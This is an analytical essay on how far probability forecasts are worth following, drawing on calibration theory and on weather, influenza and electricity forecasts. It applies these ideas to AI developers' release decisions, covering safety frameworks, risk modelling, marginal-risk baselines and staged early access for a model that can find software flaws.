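The problem comes from the forecasts of 0%, after which the event happens 20% of the time. A user who treated every "0%" as "20%" would bet on the event and earn 0.4 again. The most a user could gain by reinterpreting forecasts in this way is called the swap regret. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve the payoff, which is 0.1 per event in this example. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if the swap regret is zero for every decision, according to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026).

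Slight miscalibration can do only limited damage. Kleinberg and colleagues measure calibration error by comparing the number of events each stated probability implied with the number that happened, then adding up the differences. They prove that, for payoffs between −1 and 1, a user's shortfall against the best fixed action is at most four times this error. The bound can be loose, as in the betting example, where it allows a shortfall of 0.8 per event but the actual shortfall is 0.1.

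### Forecasting for an unknown user

A forecaster who publishes probabilities for anyone to use doesn't know the users' costs, and choosing a better general score won't solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under any bounded proper score, a forecaster can score about as well as the base rate and still leave some user much worse off than if that user had relied on the base rate.

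U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs would have from following the forecasts instead of the fixed action that was best given how often the event happened. If the average error per forecast shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, no such user does much worse per forecast in the long run than with their best fixed action.

Calibrated forecasts pass this test, but so do some badly calibrated ones. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster who would otherwise say 50% every time moves each forecast a tiny, different distance towards the correct answer. Each probability then appears only once, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The calibration error is very large, even though the forecasts are very slightly better for everyone. In the terms used in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), zero U-calibration error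 is necessary but not sufficient for calibration.

The worst case covers users with any number of possible actions, but evaluators can approximate it by checking only users with two. For each threshold, Kleinberg and colleagues define a simple score that changes direction only at that threshold, and they prove that the largest regret under these scores is at least half of the U-calibration error. This is useful for AI releases, where a developer may choose among monitoring, delay and several kinds of restriction, and outsiders are unlikely to know the loss from each.

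U-calibration guards against harmful forecasts, but it can't show which of two forecasters is more useful. Even a forecast of 1% for all 1,000 releases would have a U-calibration error of zero.

### Decision calibration

When the possible decisions are known, forecasters can aim for something narrower than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts with a set of loss functions and the decision rules that are best for them. Forecasts are decision-calibrated if, for each combination of loss function and rule, the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss.

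This has two benefits for a user whose losses are in the set. The rule that looks best according to the forecasts is at least as good as the other rules in the set, and the user knows in advance how much loss to expect. The second benefit can be missing even when the decisions are right. Suppose B had given 0.1% instead of 0.40% to its 992 low-risk releases. With $C = 1$, the developer would have restricted the same eight releases, but it would have expected a total loss of 107 and had an actual loss of 408. Zhao and colleagues note that users often have to rely on the expected loss because they learn the outcomes late or not at all, as when a hospital can't follow up every patient.

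If the set includes every possible loss, decision calibration is the same as full calibration. The narrower version was designed for problems with many possible outcomes, such as telling skin diseases apart from photographs. The data needed for full calibration there can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration needs a manageable amount of data if users choose between a limited number of actions. The guarantee covers average losses across a population, so the expected loss may still be wrong for an individual patient or release.

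A forecast can give an accurate estimate of costs without being useful, as a constant forecast of 1% also does for the developer in the example. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) therefore compares weather models by both the gap between expected and actual costs and the size of the actual costs.

### Scores for a stated range of costs

Averaging over only the cost-loss ratios that are plausible for the decision is a compromise between using a general score and using one user's exact costs. Flores and colleagues give a simple way to do this for a range from $a$ to $b$. Their method raises every forecast below $a$ to $a$, lowers every forecast above $b$ to $b$, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. Dividing the result by $b - a$ gives the average excess expense over the range, apart from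 a constant factor.

Flores and colleagues tested this on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines have set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. One model was trained with an internal threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the other three models' 0.0263. But over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it scored best, with an average excess loss about 18% lower than the others. A doctor choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the most useful model for this decision.

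To choose the range, Flores and colleagues suggest ruling out thresholds so low that the harm of treatment would outweigh any realistic benefit, and thresholds so high that no patient would want to wait for that much certainty. They found that moderate changes to the range left the breast cancer ranking unchanged. In the AI release example, the ranking does depend on the range. For ratios from 0.005 to 0.02, the average excess expense is 3.1 times $L$ with A's forecasts and 4.0 times $L$ with B's. If the upper limit is raised to 0.05, B's forecasts do better, at 3.9 times $L$ against 4.5 for A's. An evaluator who chose the range after seeing the forecasts could choose which set ranks higher, so it would be better to state the range first.

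Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, generalise the approach to any stated distribution of costs and to other kinds of decisions, such as selecting a fixed number of cases. They also show that calibration error doesn't rank forecasters by their usefulness in two-action decisions, whatever distribution of costs one assumes. This is compatible with the guarantee that zero calibration error protects users from doing worse than a fixed action. A forecaster with a smaller calibration error than another may well be less useful.

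In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the new scores generally matched the usefulness of models better than standard scores did, and they held up fairly well when the assumed costs were wrong. The advantage was modest in a more realistic test, in which a wind farm had to decide how much electricity to sell a day ahead. Agreement between rankings was measured on a scale where 1 means identical and around 0 means unrelated. The median was 0.16 for both new scores and −0.24 for calibration error. Some results were negative even for the new scores.

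If nobody can state the costs, it may be possible to infer suitable weights from past results. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) train a neural network to weight a proper score so that it matches how well decisions based on the forecasts turned out. They designed the method for tasks such as stocking a shop, where there are many past forecasts, each with a profit or loss. A developer with a few major releases a year would have very little training data and would probably have to state a range of costs instead.

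## Do skill and value come apart in real forecasts?

Researchers have compared the value of real weather, influenza and electricity price forecasts with their standard scores. The forecasts with the best scores were often not the most useful, although some of this evidence depends on invented costs or very few events.

### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig compared two systems that forecast European weather up to 15 days ahead. One is the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which simulates the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. The other is ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on records of past weather. For 2021, each system produced 50 possible outcomes per forecast.

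The main standard score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For night-time temperatures, the machine-learning model scored slightly worse than the other system at 7 and 10 days ahead and about the same at 15.

In the frost task, a farmer chooses whether to protect plants overnight. The plants die if the temperature falls to a critical value or below, and are safe if it stays at least 3°C above that value. Raeth and Ludwig varied the critical value from −4°C to 4°C. Failing to protect plants that die costs $10r$, and protecting plants that were safe costs $10(1-r)$, with intermediate costs in the 3-degree band. If $r$ is 0.7, for example, the two mistakes cost 7 and 3. Protection that saves the crop counts as free, so these costs are in addition to what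 a farmer with perfect foresight would pay, and the cost-loss ratio is $1-r$.

At 15 days ahead, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for sensitive plants, which die in mild cold. A farmer cares only about temperatures close to the one that kills the crop, but the CRPS adds up errors at all temperatures. An advantage in severe cold can therefore cancel out a disadvantage near freezing, so the difference in costs doesn't show up in the score.

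A consistent warm or cold bias in the forecasts could also have produced such a pattern, since it would help farmers who lose little money from one kind of mistake. Raeth and Ludwig think this is unlikely to be the main reason. They saw no consistent bias in forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead, and the systems still differed in how well they predicted the farmer's costs when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

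The pattern was similar but weaker when the decision was whether to protect people from heat. Ten days ahead, the machine-learning model's forecasts led to costs up to 9% lower than the other system's when the critical temperature was high. With a critical temperature of 36°C, though, the two systems led to identical costs in much of central Europe, because it never got hot enough there for either forecast to trigger protection.

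In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm must either promise an amount of power in advance, from 10% to 100% of capacity in steps of 10%, or switch the turbines off. Larger promises earn more, but the operator pays a penalty for any shortfall. Here the two systems led to nearly the same costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the eleven options cover the whole range of wind power, and errors cost about the same everywhere in that range. The operator's costs therefore depend on overall accuracy, which is roughly what the CRPS measures. If they are right, standard scores should be a better guide for decisions with many graded options than for a single yes-or-no choice at an extreme threshold.

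These results show that rankings can change with the decision, but the percentages may not apply to any actual farmer. Raeth and Ludwig looked for published cost functions for weather decisions, found none, and made up plausible ones. The 15% and 11% are the largest differences among many combinations of temperature and cost, all from a single year. They are also percentages of the cost of mistakes, so they would be smaller as a share of the farmer's total spending on protection and losses to frost. Each system was judged against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which might account for some of the difference.

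*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learning systems and also finds that the better choice depends on the user's costs. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system catches more of the dangerous events, so it is better when protection is cheap. The machine-learning system raises fewer false alarms there and is better when protection costs more.

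### Severe influenza seasons

In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight Challenge, research groups forecast each influenza season while it is under way. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) asked how useful some of these forecasts would have been to a health authority deciding whether to prepare for a severe season. Running vaccination campaigns and adding vaccination capacity to prepare costs $C$. If the authority does not prepare and the season is severe, it loses $L$.

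A season counts as severe if, at its peak, more than 6.6% of outpatient visits are for influenza-like illness. In the first week that such visits rise above their usual off-season level, the authority decides whether to prepare. As in the cost-loss model, it prepares if the forecast probability of a severe season is greater than $C/L$. The baseline policy applies the same rule to the historical probability of 0.32, so the authority prepares every year if its $C/L$ is below 0.32 and never otherwise.

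Gerlee and colleagues averaged each model's relative value over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. The best model, CU-BMA, averaged 0.47. ReichLab-KDE, which uses only data from earlier seasons, averaged 0.06. The other five individual models averaged below zero, so most of the models were worse than the historical probability on average over these ratios. Four of the five averaged between −0.10 and −0.24, and the last averaged −2.60.

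An earlier evaluation ranked the same models very differently, using a modified logarithmic score. CU-BMA and ReichLab-KDE, the only two models with positive average value, ranked second to last and last. The four models with the best log scores all had negative average value. The two rankings are not directly comparable, however, because the log score depends on the probability a model gave to a narrow range around the actual result, while the value calculation uses only the probability of exceeding 6.6%.

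The forecasts of CU-BMA show where its value came from. (The 2011 season is missing because influenza never rose above its off-season level.)

| Season starting | Forecast probability | Severe? | Prepare if $C/L$ = 0.35? | Prepare if $C/L$ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.0% | no | no | no |
| 2012 | 2.6% | no | no | no |
| 2013 | 2.3% | no | no | no |
| 2014 | 9.3% | no | no | no |
| 2015 | 38.5% | no | yes | no |
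| 2016 | 1.8% | no | no | no |
| 2017 | 54.5% | yes | yes | yes |

At a ratio of 0.5, an authority using the model would have prepared only in 2017, as it would have with perfect forecasts, so the relative value is 1. At ratios above 0.545, neither an authority using the model nor one using the historical probability would ever have prepared, so the relative value is 0.

At a ratio of 0.3, the baseline policy of preparing in all seven seasons would have cost $2.1L$. Following CU-BMA would have cost $0.6L$ and perfect forecasts $0.3L$, which gives a relative value of 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. But only one of the seven seasons (14%) was severe, compared with 32% historically. Never preparing would have cost $L$, and the model's relative value against that policy is 0.57. Some of the model's apparent value therefore comes from using a baseline that was poorly suited to these seasons.

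The result also depends heavily on one forecast. If CU-BMA had given 5% instead of 54.5% in 2017, its average relative value would have been about −0.1, no better than that of the models with the top log scores. Gerlee and colleagues acknowledge that seven seasons are very few and suggest using weekly forecasts to get more cases.

They attribute the negative averages to large losses at small cost-loss ratios. At a ratio of 0.05, preparing every year costs only $0.35L$ over the seven seasons. A model that gave the 2017 season a probability below 5% would have cost the authority at least $L$, so its relative value would have been about −2.2 or lower.

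However, small ratios can't explain most of the −2.60. Even if a model's forecasts had led to preparation in every season except the severe one, ratios below 0.32 would have lowered its average by only about 0.3. The rest must have come from needless preparation at higher ratios. At a ratio of 0.9, perfect forecasts would have saved only $0.1L$ over never preparing, while each needless preparation costs $0.9L$ and so lowers relative value by 9. An average over all ratios can therefore depend mostly on users who had little to gain from any forecast. An average over the ratios a real health authority might face would be more useful, but Gerlee and colleagues did not yet have such a range.

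They also give a more general reason why the rankings can differ. Two models might forecast the peak with the same spread, one too high and the other too low by the same amount. If the possible peaks follow a bell curve, the models have the same expected log score. But if the true probability of a severe season is 20%, the cost-loss ratio is 0.05, and only the high forecast leads the authority to prepare, the high forecast costs $0.05L$ on average and the low one costs $0.2L$.

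### Electricity at real prices

Electricity markets provide better evidence about costs, because researchers can use the prices that buyers paid. *Beyond skill scores* considers a French buyer who needs electricity for every day of the coming month. The buyer can pay a fixed price before the month begins, or wait and buy each day's electricity one day ahead at the daily price. Cold weather raises demand, which tends to raise the daily price but not the fixed one. The baseline policy is always to wait, because the fixed price was higher on average from 2010 to 2018.

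The simulated buyer predicted demand from temperature forecasts and bought early only for days when it predicted high demand. Perfect knowledge of demand would have saved €2.50 per megawatt-hour, on an average price of about €45. When real forecasts had value, they saved between €0.30 and €2.10, depending on the season and the buyer's needs.

ECMWF's seasonal forecasts saved the buyer no money, although they predicted temperature about as well as the two other systems in the study. ECMWF starts these forecasts on the first of each month, just after the buyer's last chance to pay the fixed price for that month. The buyer therefore had to use the previous month's forecast, and no temperature accuracy score could have shown that it would be at least 28 days old by the time it applied.

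Some other forecasts were more valuable than their scores suggested. By 15 to 20 days ahead, two standard measures of error showed no improvement on the long-run average. Yet forecasts from a US system for more than 15 days ahead still saved money in most cases, if the buyer paid early only for days in the top third of predicted demand. If the buyer paid early whenever predicted demand was above normal, those forecasts were no better than always waiting, and sometimes worse. The buyer only needed to know when demand would be unusually high, and the forecasts could give some indication of that even when their temperatures were too inaccurate to score well. (The comparison used the same nine years for both rules, so the better rule may look slightly too good.)

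More accurate electricity price forecasts don't reliably produce higher profits. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the model with the smallest errors in nearly all years and markets did not earn more than its rivals. On the European exchange EPEX, improvements in accuracy did not seem to correlate with improvements in profit. The relationship was clearer in the Iberian and New England markets, where only the most accurate methods beat the benchmark.

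Profit is also an imperfect test of a forecast, because it can favour a model that underestimates risk. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) simulates the owner of a large battery who buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. It tests seven forecasting models on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. The models with the best scores earned the most when the owner simply maximised expected profit. When the owner was very averse to risk, a model with worse scores earned the most, but bad days came much more often than it predicted. A cautious owner might well have preferred a less profitable model that described the risk correctly.

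Hirsch and Ziel also point out that profit may depend on only a small part of a forecast. If a battery charges in one hour and discharges in one hour, its owner only needs to know which hour will be cheapest and which later hour will be most expensive. The forecast could be badly wrong about every other hour and the owner would still earn the maximum profit. With a battery that takes four hours to charge, the same forecast could perform terribly. Past profits are a good guide if the decision stays the same, but a good general score is safer if the decision is likely to change.

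### Potential and realised value

All the values so far are potential values. They show what someone would have gained by following a stated rule every time, and real people may not do that.

Suppose someone follows the forecasts on a fraction $w$ of occasions and the baseline policy on the rest. If those occasions are typical, the average expense is $wE_{\text{forecast}} + (1-w)E_{\text{baseline}}$, and the realised relative value is $wV$. For example, users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 who followed Finley's tornado forecasts half the time would have got a relative value of about 0.24 instead of 0.47.

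In *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009), Antony Millner modelled how users might learn whether to trust a forecast. The usual calculation of a forecast's value assumes that users know exactly how good the forecast is. In Millner's model, they learn from experience and become more likely to repeat choices that have worked out well. These users get less than the forecast's potential value, and the gap is largest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts with intermediate skill. This makes sense because there is little value to lose at extreme ratios or with very poor forecasts, and excellent forecasts seldom mislead users.

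The influenza table shows how experience can mislead. A health authority with a ratio of 0.35 that followed CU-BMA would have prepared only once before 2017, in 2015, and that season was mild. By the autumn of 2017, following the model would have cost it $0.35L$ and ignoring it would have cost nothing. If the authority had concluded that the model wasn't worth following, it would have been unprepared for the one severe season. Over all seven seasons, following the model would have cost $0.7L$ and ignoring it $L$, a potential relative value of 0.46. An authority that gave up on the model in 2017 would have realised none of that value, and would have been worse off than if it had never used the model, because it had also spent $0.35L$ preparing in 2015.

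False alarms are a particular concern for public warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith changed the cost-loss model to describe how people actually respond to warnings, and asked whether forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable by accounting for this response. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. It finds that such assumptions can substantially change the conclusions drawn from skill alone.

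People may also never start using a forecast. Millner and Washington (2011), in *What determines perceived value of seasonal climate forecasts?*, note that regional forums in Africa had been issuing seasonal forecasts for over ten years, but that there were few examples of anyone using them. They model a farmer dividing land between a high-yield crop that is sensitive to temperature and a steadier crop that usually yields less. The value the farmer places on a forecast depends on wealth, dislike of risk and trust in the forecast. Because the model assumes that farmers understand probabilities and act on them rationally, Millner and Washington treat its estimates of value as an upper limit. They also found few direct tests of whether models like this predict what people do, so there is much less evidence about realised value than about potential value.

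### What AI risk lacks

These fields have two advantages over AI risk. The first is that their outcomes recur often. Raeth and Ludwig could compare forecasts with the weather across Europe throughout a year, and *Beyond skill scores* used nine years of daily prices. Influenza returns every year, although seven seasons were too few to settle which model was best. AI developers can similarly count frequent, minor misbehaviour, but major releases are few, and the most serious harms may never have happened.

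The other advantage is that people can at least estimate the costs. *Beyond skill scores* derives a cost-loss ratio of 0.6 to 0.7 for its electricity buyer from market prices. Gerlee and colleagues think an exact ratio for influenza is impossible, but they list what would go into an estimate. The cost of preparing includes advertising and extra vaccine doses. The loss includes hospital treatment, lost wages and lasting damage to health, which health economists have ways to convert into money.

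An AI developer can probably estimate the revenue it would lose by delaying a release for a month. The loss from a large cyberattack that its model made possible would be much harder to estimate, because there are few precedents and most of the loss would fall on other people. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, so could the cost-loss ratio. Finley's forecasts were useful only across a 33-fold range of ratios, so a developer with that much uncertainty could not have told whether forecasts like his were worth following.

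## Which baseline policy should an AI risk forecast have to beat?

Suppose an AI developer can release a new model to everyone, restrict it at first to organisations it has vetted, or delay it for more safety work. Let $p$ be the probability that full release would cause a serious incident, which would cost 1,000. Restricting the model costs 20 and cuts the expected harm by four-fifths. Delaying it costs 100 and, for simplicity, removes the risk entirely.

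| Action | Expected expense | Cheapest when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | $1{,}000p$ | below 2.5% |
| Restricted release | $20 + 200p$ | between 2.5% and 40% |
| Delay | 100 | above 40% |

Solving $1{,}000p = 20 + 200p$ gives the first decision threshold, 2.5%, and solving $20 + 200p = 100$ gives the second, 40%.

The developer thinks, based on experience with similar models, that $p$ has an 80% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 10%. The average $p$ is 2.8%, so the expected expense is 28 for always releasing, 25.6 for always restricting and 100 for always delaying. Suppose the developer can learn from a forecast which kind of model it has. It releases the 1% models, at an expected expense of 10, and restricts the 10% models, at an expected expense of 40. The average expected expense is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16.

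The forecast therefore saves 12 compared with always releasing, 9.6 compared with always restricting, and 84 compared with always delaying. Perfect forecasts would reduce the expense to 2.8, because the developer would delay only the 2.8% of models that would otherwise cause an incident. The forecast's relative value is 0.48 against always releasing, 0.42 against always restricting, and 0.86 against always delaying. An evaluator could make the forecast look twice as good by comparing it with always delaying, which makes no sense for a developer with these costs.

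### The value of information

Wilks's scheme avoids this problem, because its baseline is the best action available without the forecast. Decision theorists call the saving over that baseline the value of information:

$$\text{value of information} = \min_a \sum_p w_p\, e(a,p) - \sum_p w_p \min_a e(a,p)$$

As before, $w_p$ is how often the forecast is $p$, and $e(a,p)$ is the expected expense of action $a$ at that probability. Here the value is 25.6 − 16 = 9.6, which is the most the developer should pay for the forecast. A forecasting team that cost 11 per model would seem worthwhile compared with releasing every model, but the developer would do better to restrict every model and not hire the team.

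Greater forecast skill doesn't always increase the value of information. Suppose a better forecast splits the 10% models into two equal groups, at 5% and 15%. Compared with a constant forecast of 2.8%, the expected Brier skill rises from 4.8% to 6.6%. But both new probabilities are between 2.5% and 40%, so the developer still restricts all of these models. The average expense of restricting them remains 40, and the value of information remains 9.6. If the forecast had instead split them into equal groups at 1% and 19%, the developer could have released the 1% group openly and saved another 1.2.

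### Capability thresholds

Many large developers have published safety frameworks that base deployment decisions on what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before first deploying it outside the company, but can skip the test for low-risk deployments, such as to a few trusted testers. If the model reaches none of the levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches a level for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, Google can still deploy it if it judges that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, which is above its "High" threshold, even if it has no plans to release the model.

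A capability threshold can be a harder baseline to beat than any fixed action, because the developer already learns something from the tests. Say the developer in the example has a test that flags all the 10% models and a quarter of the 1% models. It restricts the flagged models and releases the rest. Its expected expense has three parts:

- 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the 1% models it releases
- 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 for the 1% models it restricts unnecessarily
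- 0.2 × 40 = 8 for the 10% models it restricts

The threshold policy's total is 18.4, and a forecast that perfectly separates the two kinds of model lowers it by only 2.4. Three-quarters of the forecast's apparent advantage over always restricting came from information the developer already had. A threshold policy based on a poor test is much easier to beat. If the test flagged half of each group, the policy's total would be 26.8, which is higher than the total for always restricting.

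Companies' actual thresholds are hard to use as baselines because they often don't determine the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what the companies would do. A company might behave more consistently than its framework requires, but an outsider can't calculate a policy's expected loss without knowing what action it leads to.

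The policies also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. What Anthropic would do without a forecast therefore depends partly on its competitors.

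Researchers disagree about whether developers should act on capabilities or on estimates of risk. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They want experts to agree on a clear threshold when they design a test, so that nobody has to argue about it after seeing the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that developers' current thresholds have too little connection to evidence about real attacks, and propose probabilistic models that combine test results with such evidence. Measuring decision value is one way to settle the disagreement for a particular release. Estimating risk is worth the extra work if it improves enough decisions compared with using the threshold alone.

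### How risk models produce a probability

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, a scenario combines a kind of attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group using ransomware against small companies. There are 560 possible combinations, so the modellers select a smaller set based on past attacks, plausibility and how much AI might help.
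2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. The result is the baseline risk.
4. Choose indicators of an AI model's abilities. The modellers mainly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and avoid those on which the best models already score near the maximum.
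5. Ask experts how much a model with given abilities would help. A question might be how likely a criminal group would be to develop working malware if the hardest benchmark task its model could reliably solve was task X. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. They give a range as well as a best guess. The modellers also use language models as simulated experts.
6. Combine the estimates by drawing many sets of values at random from the experts' ranges, which gives a distribution for the total harm.

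In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year without AI, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.04 × $200,000, or $4 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to eight and the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to $11.5 million. The damage nearly triples although none of the three inputs doubles. In the release example, an estimate of this kind could replace $1{,}000p$.

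There is still little evidence that such estimates are accurate. As a check on the third step, Murray and colleagues altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch some errors, but the check involved only one reviewer and didn't compare the other nine probabilities with real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate the models properly. They argue that numbers at least make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and damage doesn't rise at all, someone can investigate why.

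It is also unclear how much risk models would improve on capability thresholds, since both rely on capability tests. If estimated risk depended only on one benchmark score and always rose with it, acting when the risk passed 2.5% would be the same as acting when the score passed some number. The risk model could then help only by showing that the developer had set the threshold too high or too low. A risk model can do more when it includes information the threshold leaves out, such as the number of likely attackers, or how two capabilities that are tolerable separately become dangerous together.

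A developer also needs a separate estimate for each option. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies SaferAI's method, calculates the risk added when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. One developer's release might add much less risk, because attackers may already have other models. A restricted release might add even less, because fewer attackers would have access to the new model.

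### Baseline risk and marginal risk

A baseline policy is a rule for acting, which makes it different from a baseline risk, which is an amount of harm. Marginal risk is how much an AI system adds to the baseline risk, so it depends on what that baseline includes.

Suppose the chance of a major attack next year is 5% without AI, 8% with existing AI models, and 9% if a developer releases its new model. The marginal risk of releasing the new model is four percentage points if the baseline is a world without AI, and one point if the baseline includes existing models. With the costs in the release example, the developer would restrict the model if the marginal risk were four points and release it if the risk were one point.

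*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. It found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Google, for instance, considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

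The baseline for a single release decision should include existing models, because they will still be available if the developer holds back its own. Holding it back would therefore reduce the chance of an attack by only one point. If the developer attributed all four points to its release, it might pay for restrictions that prevented very little harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have used similar reasoning to justify lowering their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

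But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can become very high. Suppose four more developers each release a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack. Each can call its own contribution small because its baseline includes the earlier models, but together they raise the chance from 9% to 13%. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the alternative of a fixed historical standard, which is a clear and consistent benchmark but could handicap a developer's work, depending on what its competitors do.

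The right baseline depends on who is deciding what. A government setting a rule for all developers can affect all of their releases, so it should count the combined increase in risk. A single developer can affect much less, although perhaps more than it assumes. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, even if a similar model is already available. Companies may also misjudge how capable a competitor's model is or how good its safeguards are. And if one company lowers its safeguards, others may lower theirs too, so a developer can't treat its competitors' behaviour as fixed.

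Whichever baseline a developer uses, the calculation requires the absolute increase in risk, a point *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* makes about risk thresholds in general. A rise from 8% to 9% and a rise from 0.08% to 0.09% are both increases of one-eighth, but the first adds 100 times as much expected harm if the loss is the same.

### When one policy nearly always wins

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares several policies for releasing an AI model that can help defenders find and fix software flaws but can also help attackers exploit them. The developer can release the model to everyone at once, give defenders early access, or withhold it from both sides.

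Landolt and colleagues simulate a race between attackers and defenders over each software flaw. Defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and distribute a fix, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the published fix, and turn it into a working attack. If both sides get a better model at the same time, both speed up, but the attackers still tend to finish first. As the model available to both sides improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defenders' overall losses hardly change. Early access lets defenders use the new model while attackers are still using the previous one.

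Nobody can measure directly how quickly each side would work, so Landolt and colleagues took estimates from a simulated panel of five experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. For each new model, they then drew 150 sets of values from the range of estimates and found the best policy for each set. These are the results with a single software flaw:

| New model | Previous model | Draws in which early access was best | Median head start | Average reduction in attack frequency |
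|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The reduction in attacks is relative to immediate public release. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. (Anthropic did in fact give selected organisations early access to that model.)

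If early access is best in 95% of cases, a perfect forecast of the model's effects on both sides would change the choice of policy only 5% of the time, and its value would depend on how much switching saved in those cases. If switching saved 2 each time, the forecast would be worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per release. If switching saved 200, the forecast would be worth 10. We therefore can't conclude that better forecasts are worthless just from the percentage of draws that a policy wins, particularly if the remaining draws might include a catastrophe.

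A forecast could also help a developer decide how long early access should last. The middle 80% of the estimated head starts ran from eight to 36 weeks for o4-mini and from nine to 15 weeks for Mythos Preview, so a forecast that narrowed the range would have helped less for Mythos Preview.

The 80% to 95% figures leave out some of the most important uncertainties. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the loss from delaying public release, so they tried a range of values and used 0.05 per week for their main results, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw. They chose 0.05 from the range in which some head start is worthwhile but extending it eventually loses more than it gains. The 24-week head start for Mythos Preview improves the defenders' position by 3.48, while the loss from delay is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. If that loss were more than 0.145 per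 week, the same head start would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. Measuring the loss from delay might therefore be more useful to a developer than improving its estimate of the model's hacking ability.

The simulation also assumes that attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere during the head start, but a competitor's release or a theft could end the defenders' advantage early. The five simulated experts are all the same language model, so they may disagree less than five real experts would, and the true range of uncertainty is probably wider.

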